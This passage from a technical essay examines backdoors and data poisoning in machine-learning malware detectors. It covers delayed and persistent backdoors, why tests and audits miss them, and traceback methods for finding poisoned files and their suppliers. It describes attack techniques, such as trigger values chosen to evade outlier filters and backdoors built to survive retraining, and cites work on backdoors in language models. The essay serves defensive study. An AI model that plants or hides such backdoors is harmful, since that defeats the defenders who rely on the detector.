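A hidden backdoor can also reappear after the owner fine-tunes or retrains the model, as Ding, Yang and colleagues (2026) note of earlier attacks in *Delayed Backdoor Attacks*. Their own attack needs no further training. It counts the inputs that contain a trigger and changes the model's answers only after the count reaches a threshold. In tests on four text-classification tasks with a threshold of 500, almost no attacks succeeded before the 500th trigger, and between 98.7% and 100% succeeded afterwards.

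This counter comes from a small logic module, not from poisoned data. Ding and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the model file in transit to the victim and adds the module to the model's structure. An ordinary file classifier cannot keep a count because its weights stay fixed until the next update, so until then it gives the same file the same score every day. A detector that reads a date among its features could learn a rule tied to that date, but that rule would be an ordinary trigger.

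The counter also resets to zero when the owner reloads the model, unless the attacker prevents this. A vendor that builds each new model from its own code would not carry the module over. The experiment shows what someone who has tampered with a model file can do, but it gives no evidence that an outsider who only uploads files could produce the same delay.

### When poison leaves the data, and when its effect leaves the model

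For an attacker who is saving a trigger for later, what matters is how the vendor retrains.

If the vendor trains each new model from scratch on everything it has ever collected, the poisoned samples stay in every later training set. Their share falls as the archive grows, which may weaken their effect. In Severi and colleagues' tests on the tree model, a lower poisoning rate made the attack less effective.

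Retraining from scratch doesn't fully repair a poisoned model if some of the poison remains in the training data. In *Potion*, Schoepf (2024) compared ways of repairing a model when its owner has found only part of the poison. Removing the known items and retraining healed only 40.68% of the poison, because the new model learned the trigger again from the items nobody had found. Schoepf's method, which edits the trained model instead, healed 93.72%.

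If a detector is retrained from scratch on a sliding window, poisoned files can no longer influence it directly once they fall outside the window, because each new model starts without the previous model's weights.

The effect can still outlast the poisoned files if an old model is used to label or select data for the new one. Suppose the vendor uses its current detector's verdicts as labels. A backdoored detector passes a malicious file with the trigger, the pipeline labels the file benign, and the next model learns the same rule from it. The new file then stays in the training window for its own full term. Anomaly detectors that train on whatever they have accepted have the same feedback loop. If their window holds a fixed number of accepted records, old poison leaves only as the detector accepts new ones, so it leaves more slowly once the detector starts rejecting legitimate activity.

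With fine-tuning, the poison can be gone from the data after a single update, but every later version inherits the weights it shaped. Clean files without the trigger never contradict the backdoor directly. Instead, the backdoor weakens through catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data overwrites the weights that held a neural network's earlier learning. In *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors*, Pham, Ta and colleagues (2024) attribute the success of some fine-tuning defences mainly to this process, and they designed backdoors to withstand it.

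### How quickly backdoors fade

The most direct measurements come from continual learning, which studies how to train a model on a series of tasks without losing the earlier ones. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2025) planted three well-known kinds of backdoor in the first of five image tasks, then trained the network on the other four. Attention maps for a picture of a dog with the trigger show the network's attention moving from the trigger back to the dog's face after a few tasks, when the network again gave the right answer. They conclude that existing backdoors do not persist.

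The team's averages are less clear-cut. With one of the learning algorithms, the three attacks succeeded on average 73% to 75% of the time over the five tasks. Even if the weakest attack had succeeded every time on the first task, it would have averaged about 66% over the other four. These backdoors faded, but that success rate would still be useful to an attacker.

Guo and colleagues then built two attacks meant to last, which averaged 90% and 92% in the same comparison. One changes the code that calculates the model's error during training. The other controls the training of a single task and places the backdoor in the neurons that matter most for that task. In a separate measurement, such neurons changed by 0.05 on average over the later tasks, compared with 0.36 for randomly chosen ones. When the team put the backdoor in random neurons instead, it failed from the second task onwards.

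The second attack also lasted in a text classifier that learned ten tasks in turn. Its success rate averaged 93.4% and was still 85% on the final task. But both attacks require control over code or part of the training, which someone who can only upload files doesn't have. The tests of ordinary backdoors are therefore a better guide to what poisoned data can do.

Whether the damage survives retraining also depends on how the vendor keeps the detector from forgetting old malware. In Guo and colleagues' measurements, methods that penalise changes to important weights altered the network less than methods that replay old data. Keeping those weights stable helps the detector remember old malware, but it also helps preserve any backdoor that depends on them. Replaying old files carries a different risk, because the stored files may include the poison.

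However, *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Class-Incremental Learning via Structural Invariant Anchoring* (2026) reports that neurons do not stay stable in class-incremental learning, where a model must keep adding new categories, as a classifier of malware families would. It calls backdoor persistence in that setting an open question and proposes a new attack for it. For language models, Cui, Han and colleagues write in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks Under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* that researchers have rarely examined whether backdoors survive users' fine-tuning after release.

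There is little evidence from security data on how long a backdoor survives retraining. In *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, Yudin, Reddy and colleagues (2024) worked with a network intrusion detector and an Android malware detector. They started from a model that already contained a backdoor and studied how to tell files with the trigger from files that were unusual because of concept drift, rather than how long the backdoor lasts. None of the malware studies discussed here follows a backdoor through months of retraining, so nobody can yet say how fast one would fade in a working detector.

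### A backdoor that outlives the record of its sender

Suppose a vendor retrains its detector from scratch at the end of every week on the latest 26 weeks of files. It keeps its submission logs, which record who sent each file, for 13 weeks. In week 0, an attacker uploads harmless programs that contain a trigger, and antivirus engines correctly label them benign. These programs make up 2.6% of that week's files, or 0.1% of the training set if every week brings the same number of files. Yang and colleagues used the same 0.1% rate for Jigsaw Puzzle. Assume this is enough to plant the backdoor.

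| Period | Poisoned files | Record of the sender | Detector in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 0 | Arrive | Available | Clean |
| Weeks 1 to 13 | In the training set | Available | Backdoored |
| Weeks 14 to 26 | In the training set | Deleted | Backdoored |
| From week 27 | Outside the window | Deleted | Clean |

The attacker releases malware with the trigger in week 20. The detector in service that week was trained on files from weeks −6 to 19, including the poisoned ones, and it lets the malware through. The vendor still has the poisoned programs, but at the end of week 13 it deleted the record of who sent them. For 13 weeks in all, the detector contains a backdoor that the vendor can no longer trace to a sender.

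If analysts don't discover the missed malware until week 30, the poisoning will no longer affect the detector. The version in use by then was not trained on the poisoned files and may well catch the malware. Someone who tests only that version could easily attribute the earlier miss to concept drift.

The dates depend on how the vendor retrains. If it trains on an archive that already covers three years, the same files would be only about 0.017% of the training set, which might be too little to plant the backdoor. If they were enough, the backdoor could last as long as the vendor kept the archive.

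If the vendor instead fine-tunes the previous model on each week's files, the poison makes up 2.6% of one batch and is out of the training data a week later. By week 20, the model has gone through 19 clean updates. If each update removed 5% of the poison's remaining effect, 38% of the original effect would be left. At 20% per update, about 1% would be left. Both rates are invented, because no one has measured them for a security detector.

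A vendor that fine-tunes may also delete each batch after using it, so by week 20 it has neither the files nor the log. Some continual learning methods are designed for cases where rules forbid long-term storage of users' data, and *Attack on Prompt* (2025) warns that models trained this way may retain what they learned from poisoned data.

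## Why do ordinary checks miss a poisoned detector?

Before deploying a retrained detector, a vendor usually tests it on held-out files and compares its results with the previous version's. Analysts may also look through some of the new training files. A poisoned detector can pass both checks, and when it later misses malware, analysts may attribute the misses to concept drift.

### What a clean test set leaves out

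A test reveals errors only on the files it contains. A backdoored model classifies ordinary files the same way a clean one does, so both get much the same score on a test set of ordinary files. Suppose one file in a million has the trigger's combination of values. A test set of 50,000 files then has only a 5% chance of containing one. Even if it did contain one, the backdoor would add one error to the roughly 500 that a detector with 99% accuracy makes anyway.

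*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train its loan-approval model. The bank can easily check the model's accuracy on a small held-back sample, but random checks will miss unexpected behaviour on rare inputs. For a security detector, collecting more test files from the same source helps little, because the backdoor's trigger is just as rare among them.

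Average scores can also hide poisoning that needs no trigger. In the Bi-Iocane experiment, Yang and colleagues took their 60 target programs from a test set of about 48,200 files. Misclassifying all 60 would lower accuracy by only 0.12 percentage points, which can be less than the ordinary variation between training runs. The detector that reads instruction sequences had an F1 of 93.5 before poisoning. After the attack on all 60 targets with Microsoft Defender's labels, its F1 averaged 94.1 over the five poisoning rates, so an engineer who compared only those scores would have chosen the poisoned version.

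A vendor can catch some of this damage by separately testing the files where a mistake would do the most harm, such as well-known ransomware and popular software. That test would have exposed the attacks on WannaCry and the Kaspersky program, but it can't cover malware that hasn't been released yet.

### Auditing a sample of the training files

Analysts can also look for the poison itself. Yang and colleagues trained on 70% of their 241,070 files, and adding 100 poisoned files for one target gives a training set of about 168,850. If analysts examine 1,000 files chosen at random, the chance that they draw at least one poisoned file is

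1 − (1 − 1,000/168,850)^100 ≈ 45%.

More often than not, the audit finds nothing. For a 95% chance of finding a poisoned file, reviewers would have to check about 5,000 files, which would take more than 60 working days at their capacity of 80 samples a day.

Analysts who draw a poisoned file still have to recognise it. In a clean-label attack, the label is correct and the file's only oddity may be a few header values. To notice that several files share those values, analysts need at least two poisoned files in the sample, and the chance of that is about 12%. A Bi-Iocane file has a wrong label, but scanning it again gives the same wrong verdict. Reverse engineering would expose the error but takes much longer. If analysts recognise one in ten of the poisoned files they draw, the chance that this audit uncovers the attack drops to about 6%.

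### Drift as an innocent explanation

Every detector misses some malware. The monthly updated classifier that Saul and colleagues tested missed 42 of every 1,000 malicious files, which would be 4,200 in a month with 100,000 malicious files. An attacker who slips 50 triggered files past the detector raises that number by about 1%. An analyst who opens one of the 50 sees that the detector missed a new malicious program with unusual properties, but drift produces such misses too. Shifted scores are also weak evidence of poisoning, since retraining on clean data moves scores and thresholds as well.

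NSA (2025), the US signals intelligence agency, issued guidance with American, Australian, British and New Zealand partners on telling drift from an attack. The guidance describes loss of accuracy through drift as natural and expected. According to the guidance, gradual change is more likely to be drift, while abrupt and dramatic change more likely means that someone is trying to compromise the model.

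The rule would catch a crude attack, but it could miss gradual poisoning, which is deliberately slow, and a backdoor, which changes almost nothing until the attacker uses it. Abrupt changes can also have innocent causes. The guidance lists several causes of drift that could act suddenly, such as a data source that switches from miles to kilometres, or a merger that changes which files employees open.

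Running a missed file through older versions of the detector should give better evidence of the cause. If malware has changed, the older versions will probably miss the file too, because none of them has learned from anything like it. If a version trained before the suspect data arrived catches the file, something in a later update caused the error. That could still be chance, since retraining on clean data also reverses some verdicts. The vendor can measure how often this happens by retraining several times on data it trusts. The comparison is harder after gradual poisoning, because every recent version may be affected, and a version old enough to be clean may miss the file due to its age.

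Analysts who suspect a particular pattern can add it to malware that the detector normally catches. If the detector then misses that malware but a model trained on trusted data still catches it, drift is a poor explanation. The test needs the trusted model as a reference, as in Spelter and colleagues' work, because some patterns also fool clean detectors. Tian, Qiu and colleagues (2023) found in *Sparsity Brings Vulnerabilities* that a neural network trained on clean data caught only 19% of malware carrying one 16-feature pattern. The test can also miss a selective trigger such as Jigsaw Puzzle's. None of the studies described here measures how often the test would give the right answer in a working security team.

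### How the detection methods work

Specialised methods look for poison in the training data, for a backdoor in the finished model, or for a trigger in an incoming file. Researchers developed many of them for images, and each relies on an assumption that may not hold for programs.

Outlier removal relies on poisoned files looking unusual. Isolation Forest, a common method, repeatedly picks a random feature and splits the files at a random point in that feature's range, until each file is separated from the rest. Unusual files take fewer splits to separate. If a feature has the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100, a random split between 1 and 100 separates 100 from the other values 97% of the time. The method fails if the poisoned files resemble ordinary ones, or if so many harmless files are unusual that the poisoned files don't stand out.

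For each file, activation clustering records the values in a trained neural network's last hidden layer, just before the output. It then uses these values to divide the files of each class into groups. The method relies on the network computing the answer "benign" differently for poisoned files, so that they form a small group of their own. It finds nothing useful if the network represents poisoned files much like other harmless files, or if unusual harmless software also forms small groups.

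The spectral signature method uses the same mathematics as the PCA traffic detector described earlier. Let r be the row of numbers that represents a file, r̄ the average for its class, and v the direction in which the class varies most. The file's suspicion score is

((r − r̄) · v)²,

and the defender removes the files with the highest scores. This works if the poisoned files help to determine v. When they make up a share ε of the class and lie a distance Δ from the rest, they add about ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance in that direction. To match an ordinary variance of σ², they would have to lie at a distance of

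Δ = σ / √(ε(1 − ε)).

That distance is about ten standard deviations if 1% of the class is poisoned, and about 100 if 0.01% is. An attack that needs very few files can therefore escape detection even if each file is quite unusual.

STRIP checks each incoming item after deployment by blending it with many others and seeing whether the model's answer changes. Blending an ordinary picture of a dog with other pictures should produce varied answers, while a trigger that overrides everything else should keep producing the attacker's answer. STRIP measures this variety as entropy, which for two classes is 1 bit when the answers split evenly and only 0.14 bits when they split 98% to 2%. But programs can't be blended the way pictures can, so the defender would have to mix feature values instead. STRIP also works only if the trigger is effective in almost any item, and a selective trigger is designed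 to work in only some items.

Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model. For each class, it searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign almost any input to that class. If one class needs a much smaller change than the others, that change may be the trigger. A malware detector usually has only two classes, which gives little basis for comparison. Even in a clean detector, there may be a small change that makes it label most malware benign.

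MNTD learns from example models and doesn't need to reconstruct the trigger, but the defender's example backdoors have to resemble the real one. As described earlier, it failed against Jigsaw Puzzle.

### Backdoors in the empty parts of the data

Tian and colleagues designed a clean-label backdoor that violates several of these assumptions at once. It uses sparse features, whose values fall mostly in a small part of their range. For example, most Windows programs have only a handful of writable sections, but a few have dozens. Because hardly any training files have values in the rest of the range, a few poisoned files can largely determine what the model learns there.

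The team also put the trigger in harmless programs that looked unlike other harmless programs. The features the model usually relies on don't predict these programs' benign labels, so it learns to give more weight to the trigger. Choosing the right files mattered more than supplying many, and adding poorly chosen files could even weaken the attack.

A neural network trained on EMBER's 600,000 labelled files, 30 of them poisoned, caught less than 0.1% of malware carrying a 16-feature trigger, while a clean network caught all of it. Accuracy on ordinary files stayed at about 99.3%, so an accuracy test on such files would not reveal the poisoning. In one test, a single poisoned file was enough. A random audit of 1,000 files would have only a 5% chance of including any of the 30.

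Those figures assume that the attacker can set any feature, but 30 files were also enough when the team used only 16 features that it could control in real programs. In a sandbox, 88 of 100 altered harmless programs still worked as before, and 81 of 100 altered malicious programs still behaved maliciously. Backdoors designed on a neural network were much less effective against the tree model LightGBM, so 30 files might not defeat a detector that uses trees. The team attributes this difference to the way tree models build if-then rules.

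The team tested eight defences against the version of the attack with controllable features, using 30 poisoned Windows files or 100 poisoned Android apps. Before any defence, the networks detected 0.018% of triggered Windows malware and 0.045% of triggered Android malware. The table gives the detection rates after applying each of the six defences that clean the data, change the training or repair the model.

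| Defence | What it does | Triggered Windows malware caught | Triggered Android malware caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation Forest | Removes unusual training files | 0.016% | 0.052% |
| Activation clustering | Removes small groups of training files | 0.008% | 0.038% |
| Autoencoder | Replaces each file's features with a reconstruction | 2.2% | 44.6% |
| DP-SGD | Limits each file's influence on training and adds noise | 96–100% | 94–97% |
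| Adversarial neuron pruning | Removes neurons that react strongly to small changes | 0.018% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial training | Trains on files altered to cause errors | 0.011% | 0.050% |

Isolation Forest removed 6,839 harmless Windows files and none of the 30 poisoned ones. Activation clustering removed 39,343 harmless files and two poisoned ones. DP-SGD nearly eliminated the backdoor, but accuracy on ordinary Windows files fell from 99.3% to about 86%, which would make the detector useless. On Android, accuracy fell from 98.3% to between 91% and 92%.

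The other two defences try to find the backdoor in the trained model. Neural Cleanse reconstructed a 37-feature trigger for Windows and a four-feature one for Android. Both made malware look benign, but neither contained any of the 16 features in the real trigger. On the Windows models, MNTD reached an AUC of 0.84 when the team also tuned its test inputs and 0.51 when they didn't. On the Android models its best AUC was 0.53, close to guessing. Tian and colleagues attribute the difference between platforms to the number of features an attacker could change, which was 35 for Windows and more than 900 for Android.

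To test their explanation further, Tian and colleagues merged rare feature values with more common neighbouring ones, which removed most of the empty space. Accuracy on ordinary Windows files stayed at about 99.2%. With 2,000 poisoned files, the network still caught 41% of triggered malware. Neural Cleanse now recovered six of the 16 trigger features, along with three wrong ones, which was enough for the team to remove most of the backdoor by further training. A filter has to be judged by how much harmless data it discards as well as how much poison it finds. Isolation Forest found 1,862 of the 2,000 poisoned files, but it also removed 206,043 harmless ones, about two thirds of those in the training set.

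### Does a stronger trigger give itself away?

A rare value makes a trigger easy for the model to learn, but it should also make the poisoned files easier to find. Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*. They kept the trigger's features fixed and changed only their values. They used LightGBM on samples of 120,000 files from EMBER's 2018 edition and 208,000 Windows files from EMBER2024, at a poisoning rate of 1%.

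The team tested eight ways of choosing values, and the table compares six of them. In each case, the attacker put the trigger in harmless files that resembled malware. "Poison found" is the share of poisoned files that Isolation Forest flagged. All figures are averages over three runs.

| How the attacker chose the values | 2018 data: attack success | 2018 data: poison found | 2024 data: attack success | 2024 data: poison found |
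|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare values | 97.9% | 100% | 99.1% | 100% |
| Common values with little influence on the verdict | 98.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% | 100% |
| Values with little influence that also occur together | 79.3% | 1.1% | 98.9% | 10.3% |
| Values near the top of the usual range | 93.7% | 6.3% | 92.7% | 29.1% |
| Combined trigger from Severi and colleagues | 86.9% | 0% | 72.3% | 2.6% |
| Values from a typical harmless file | 42.7% | 0% | 67.2% | 0% |

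The strongest triggers were the easiest to find, but an attacker could make the poison much harder to detect by accepting a slightly less effective trigger. Trigger values near the top of the usual range still worked more than 92% of the time on both datasets, and the filter missed most of the poison. Utomo and colleagues present two of their own methods as the best compromise. On the 2018 data, however, the older combined trigger had a higher average success rate than their method based on values that occur together, and none of its poison was found. The newer method's success rate varied by 19 percentage points between runs, so this comparison is uncertain.

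The choice of harmless files mattered as much as the choice of values. When the team put rare-value triggers in randomly chosen files from the 2024 data, the attack succeeded only 15.7% of the time.

Two other filters showed a similar pattern. The spectral method found 59% to 98% of the poison with the two strongest triggers, but less than 10% with the team's two preferred ones. HDBSCAN, which groups files that lie close together, found 64% to 77% with the strongest triggers and 27% to 44% with the preferred ones.

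Isolation Forest found every rare-value trigger in Utomo and colleagues' test but none of the poisoned files in Tian and colleagues' test. One likely reason is that the two filters examined different numbers of features. Utomo and colleagues gave their filter 32 selected features. If these included all 17 trigger features in the 2018 data, more than half of the filter's random cuts would fall on trigger features. Tian and colleagues report using default settings. If their filter examined all 2,351 EMBER features, about one cut in 147 would fall on their 16 trigger features. A defender who knows which features an attacker can change should therefore search those first.

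Utomo and colleagues changed feature values without building working programs, and they tested only one type of model. They also don't report whether the backdoor still works after the filter removes the files it detects. A filter that finds 99.7% of 1,200 poisoned files leaves three or four behind. That is probably too few to affect LightGBM, but Tian and colleagues' neural network learned a backdoor from a single poisoned file.

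### What cryptography can hide

Better detection methods might close these gaps, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors would defeat every practical method. They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. In symbols, for any such test A,

|P(A flags the backdoored model) − P(A flags a clean model)| is negligible.

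If backdoored models were nearly indistinguishable from clean ones, a test that flags 3% of clean models would also flag almost exactly 3% of backdoored ones, so its results would not help the defender tell them apart.

One of their constructions works with any model and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and anyone can check. The attacker adds a signature check so that the model changes its answer only when the input carries a valid signature. Someone who can query the model but not read it would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which it differs from the original. Cryptographers consider forgery infeasible for standard signature schemes, but nobody has proved it.

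The other constructions stay hidden even from a defender who can read the whole model and its training data. The attacker follows the prescribed training procedure and changes only the random numbers it uses. For a technique called random Fourier features, the proof assumes that no efficient method can solve Continuous Learning With Errors, a problem about finding a hidden pattern in noisy data. A similar construction for a simple neural network relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, another statistical problem. These proofs cover specific kinds of model, not the large neural networks or tree models that security vendors use.

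In all of this work, the attacker trains or modifies the model. This matters to a company that buys a detector from an untrusted supplier, but someone who uploads files to a vendor doesn't choose the vendor's random numbers or write signature checks into its model. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors planted through data poisoning would probably not meet their definition of undetectable, because methods such as spectral signatures can find traces of them.

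Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that attackers who can act only through the labels of training data cannot plant a trigger rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. If a model can learn the rule from a certain number of labelled examples, a defender with as many examples can run the same training and learn it too.

Kaneko tested this on four language models, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the secret rule depended on a single position in the list, the attacker's model applied it with 86% to 94% accuracy after 10,000 trigger examples, and the defender's model recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both models stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing.

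The proof doesn't cover clean-label attacks on malware detectors, in which the attacker plants the rule by altering files that are already correctly labelled. It is also about reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists, and it applies to a defender who has the model's weights and labelled examples of the trigger. A vendor doesn't have those examples before an attack. Kaneko also tried to obtain them from the backdoored model with an existing trigger-reconstruction method. This worked in every run when the trigger required up to eight separate pieces of text, but with ten pieces most runs failed within the limit of 10,000 examples.

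## Can a failure be traced to the data and the party that caused it?

Suppose a vendor finds that its detector missed a piece of ransomware, and tests on older versions suggest that a recent update caused the error. To hold someone responsible, investigators must connect the error to particular training files, the files to the account or source that supplied them, and that source to a person who meant to do harm. The table lists the evidence needed for each step and the questions that remain after it.

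| Step | Evidence needed | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| From the error to training files | The missed file, the model version that missed it, and that version's training data or stored gradients | Who supplied the files |
| From the files to an account or source | A provenance record, which is a stored account of where each file came from, who supplied it and how it got its label | Who controlled the account, and whether they knew what the files would do |
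| From the account to a person with intent | Evidence from outside the training process, such as login records, payments or proof that the same person released the ransomware | Whether the person meant to poison the detector or only to evade it |

If a vendor finds every poisoned file but has deleted its submission logs, it can still repair the detector, but nobody can determine who sent the files. Complete records would have identified the sender.

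### From the error to the training files

The most direct test is to retrain the model without a suspect file and see whether the error disappears. But removing one file rarely changes the result, because poisoned files usually cause an error together. Investigators also can't test every possible group, since just 30 files can form more than a billion groups.

*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that discards groups of innocent files until only the poisoned ones remain. The system starts from one error and the full training set. For each training file, it calculates the gradient that would push the network's last layer towards giving every class the same probability. Files that affected the network in similar ways have similar gradients, so the poisoned ones tend to lie close together. A clustering algorithm then splits the files into two groups.

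The system tests each group by unlearning it. It continues to train the network, this time towards equal probabilities on the group's files and the usual answers on all the others. Let x be the missed file, y the wrong verdict, F the original network and F⁻ the network after unlearning. The loss ℓ is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the network gives to y. The group counts as innocent if

ℓ(F⁻(x), y) ≤ ℓ(F(x), y),

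which means that the network is at least as confident in the wrong verdict after unlearning the group as before. The system discards that group, splits the remaining files again, and stops when it can discard no more.

In one test on photographs, the network assigned the wrong answer a probability of about 91% at the start (a loss of 0.09), 98% after it unlearned an innocent group (0.02), and 0.1% after it unlearned a poisoned one (6.91). The two kinds of group were therefore easy to tell apart.

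Shan and colleagues traced 1,000 errors for each of nine combinations of attack and dataset. Precision, the share of flagged items that were poisoned, was at least 98.4%. Recall, the share of poisoned items that the system flagged, was at least 96.8%. One of the nine was the backdoor that Severi and colleagues designed for malware classifiers, planted in a neural network trained on EMBER. Precision in that case was 99.2%, recall was 98.2%, and each traceback took just under an hour. At a poisoning rate of 1%, or 6,000 files, the system would flag about 5,890 of the poisoned files and about 50 harmless ones. The spectral signature method, which the team adapted for the same task, had a precision of only 2.1%.

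The few poisoned items that the system missed may contribute little to the backdoor. In a test with photographs of faces, repeating the attack without the missed items lowered its success rate by only 0.08%, compared with 1.02% when the same number of randomly chosen poisoned items were removed.

However, the malware result comes from a case that favours traceback. The trigger had 128 features, but Severi and colleagues could reliably set only 17 in working programs, and a smaller trigger might leave a weaker trace. Shan and colleagues also tested attackers who try to evade traceback, for example by adding items that fill the gap between clean and poisoned data. In one of these tests, precision fell from 99.8% to 94.1%, but the attack itself succeeded only 21% of the time. Most of the evasion tests did not include the malware backdoor.

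### Measuring the influence of each file

Influence estimation gives every training file a score for its contribution to one verdict. As with accumulative poisoning, the dot product of two gradients shows how a training step on one item changes the model's error on another. A common estimate adds up these products over several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training:

influence(z, x) = Σ η_t × (g_z · g_x).

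g_z is the gradient for training file z, g_x is the gradient for the missed file x with its wrong verdict as the label, and η_t is the training step size at checkpoint t. A positive score means training on z pushed the model towards the wrong verdict.

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) found in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* that the influence scores of poisoned files are often too low to identify them. A network learns a simple trigger quickly and soon classifies the poisoned files with high confidence, which makes their gradients, and therefore their scores, very small. In a two-class network trained with cross-entropy loss, one factor in the gradient is 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives to the file's label. That factor is 0.001 for a poisoned file with p = 99.9% and 0.4 for a difficult harmless file with p = 60%, so the harmless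 file can get a much higher score even if it has little to do with the error.

Their remedy, called renormalisation, divides each gradient by its length, so that only its direction counts:

renormalised influence(z, x) = Σ η_t × (g_z · g_x) / (‖g_z‖ × ‖g_x‖).

The table applies both formulas to five invented training files, with one checkpoint, a step size of 1 and g_x = (3, 4).

| Training file | Gradient | Influence | Renormalised influence |
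|---|---|---|---|
| A, poisoned | (0.03, 0.04) | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| B, poisoned | (0.04, 0.03) | 0.24 | 0.96 |
| C, unusual harmless program | (2.4, −1.0) | 3.2 | 0.25 |
| D, harmless program | (−0.6, 0.8) | 1.4 | 0.28 |
| E, similar malware, correctly labelled | (−0.8, −0.6) | −4.8 | −0.96 |

The ordinary score ranks the harmless programs C and D above the poisoned files, A and B. After renormalisation, A and B rank first by a wide margin. File E has a negative score under both formulas because training on it moved the model towards the right answer.

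Hammoudeh and Lowd demonstrated the problem with an experiment designed to be unrealistically easy. They trained networks to tell frogs from aeroplanes on 10,000 photographs, and added 150 images of a handwritten zero labelled as aeroplanes. Networks trained without the added images classified new zeros almost at random, while networks trained with them always classified new zeros as aeroplanes, so the 150 images clearly caused that result. Yet none of the four existing methods consistently placed the zeros among the five most influential training items, and one ranked frogs highest. With renormalisation, every method consistently ranked zeros in all top five places.

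In tests of real attacks, the best version often found every poisoned item without flagging any clean ones. The tests covered images, text and speech, but not malware.

Many malware detectors, including the LightGBM models in earlier sections, use boosted decision trees, and these formulas don't apply to them directly. The formulas use gradients with respect to a neural network's weights, which training adjusts in small steps. A tree's splits, such as whether a file has more than five sections, have no such gradients, so influence estimates for trees need a different derivation. The two malware traceback experiments described here, one by Shan and colleagues and one in the UTrace paper, both used a neural network, so they don't show how well traceback would work on trees. A vendor can still retrain a tree model without a suspect group of files and compare the verdicts, but it needs a suspect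 group to start with.

### Before anyone notices an error

Poison Forensics needs a known error to start from. Investigators therefore cannot apply it to a backdoor that an attacker has planted but not yet used, or to one that has let malware through without anyone recognising it.

Hammoudeh and Lowd offer a partial answer. An attacker who supplies few training files needs each one to have a strong effect on how the detector classifies the target file. The target should therefore have an unusual number of highly influential training items, while an ordinary file should have many weak influences and few strong ones. A vendor could calculate these influences for programs that the detector has passed and examine those with unusually many strong ones, which might expose triggered malware before anyone reports it.

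The check works only on files the vendor already has, so it can't reveal a trigger the attacker hasn't used yet. It also compares each new file with every training file at several checkpoints, which would take a lot of computation for millions of files a day. Hammoudeh and Lowd assume that the defender examines a much smaller set of inputs it has reason to worry about.

### From the files to an account

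A vendor with provenance records can look up who supplied the files it has traced. Another approach scores the suppliers directly. Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) developed this approach in *UTrace* for organisations that train a joint model on encrypted data without showing the data to one another.

Retraining a detector without each supplier's data in turn can show which supplier caused an error, unless several accounts supplied the same poison. Suppose accounts A and B each upload enough files to plant a backdoor. Removing either account's files leaves the other's in place, so the error persists and both accounts look innocent.

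Rose and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If at least one model achieves the lowest possible loss on the clean data and also on the poisoned data, then the best models for any mixture of the two are exactly those that are best on both. Removing one supplier of poisoned data changes the proportions of the mixture but not the set of best models, as long as another supplier's poison remains. The proof describes an idealised case, because real training doesn't always find a best model. Testing groups of accounts instead of single ones would not be practical, since 1,000 accounts form about 2.6 × 10²³ groups of ten.

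UTrace scores files by renormalised influence, which gives a file the same score at a given checkpoint however many copies of it exist. It then averages only each supplier's k highest scores. Suppose a supplier has 10,000 files, and 32 are poisoned and score 0.9 while the rest score 0. The average over all the files is about 0.003, too low to attract attention, but the average of the top 32 is 0.9.

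Rose and colleagues divided each dataset among ten suppliers, one to four of whom were malicious. They set the accusation threshold so that ordinary errors would lead to false accusations at a rate of 0.1%. In a test with EMBER and the backdoor from Severi and colleagues, UTrace identified 98.4% of the malicious suppliers, compared with 5.9% for a method based on unlearning each supplier's data.

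UTrace did much worse on photographs against two clean-label attacks that need little poison. Against one of them, Witches' Brew, it identified the malicious supplier half the time when there was one, 19% of malicious suppliers when there were two, and none when there were four. Yet the supplier with the highest score was malicious in every trial. Investigators could use such a ranking to decide where to look first, but at this threshold it would not support an accusation.

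A scanning service also has far more accounts than these experiments had suppliers. Suppose 100,000 accounts have supplied files and an attacker controls ten of them. If a traceback system caught all ten and falsely accused 0.1% of the others, it would name about 110 accounts, about 100 of them innocent.

### Suppliers who look guilty because of what they normally send

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, address a different source of false accusations. Their setting is federated learning, where the server can score each participant, called a client, from the updates it sends. For a particular error, the score of client i is

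s_i = −Σ α_t × (g_x · u_i),

where u_i is the client's update in training round t, g_x is the gradient for the missed input with its wrong verdict, and α_t is the server's step size. The minus sign is there because an update points in the direction in which the weights move, which is opposite to the gradient.

A client whose programs are mostly harmless will push the model towards a "benign" verdict on almost everything, including the missed malware, so its score can be as high as an attacker's. Jia and colleagues therefore calculate a second score, s′, from a random input with the same verdict. An innocent client should score high on both inputs, while an attacker should score high only on the missed malware.

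Suppose a software company has scores of s = 5 and s′ = 6, and an attacker has s = 5 and s′ = 1. The method compares each group's ratio of s′ to s with the ratio for all suspects together, (6 + 1) / (5 + 5) = 0.7. It clears the company, whose ratio of 1.2 is above 0.7, but not the attacker, whose ratio is 0.2.

This rule assumes that an attack took place. The overall ratio is a weighted average of the groups' ratios, so at least one group always lies at or below it. If any group of clients pushed the model towards the wrong verdict on average, the rule marks at least one client as malicious, even when no attack caused the error. Jia and colleagues start from an error already attributed to an attack, and they describe how to adapt their method to check whether that attribution is right. They report accurate results on five datasets, including against attackers who tried to evade the method.

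### What the vendor must have kept

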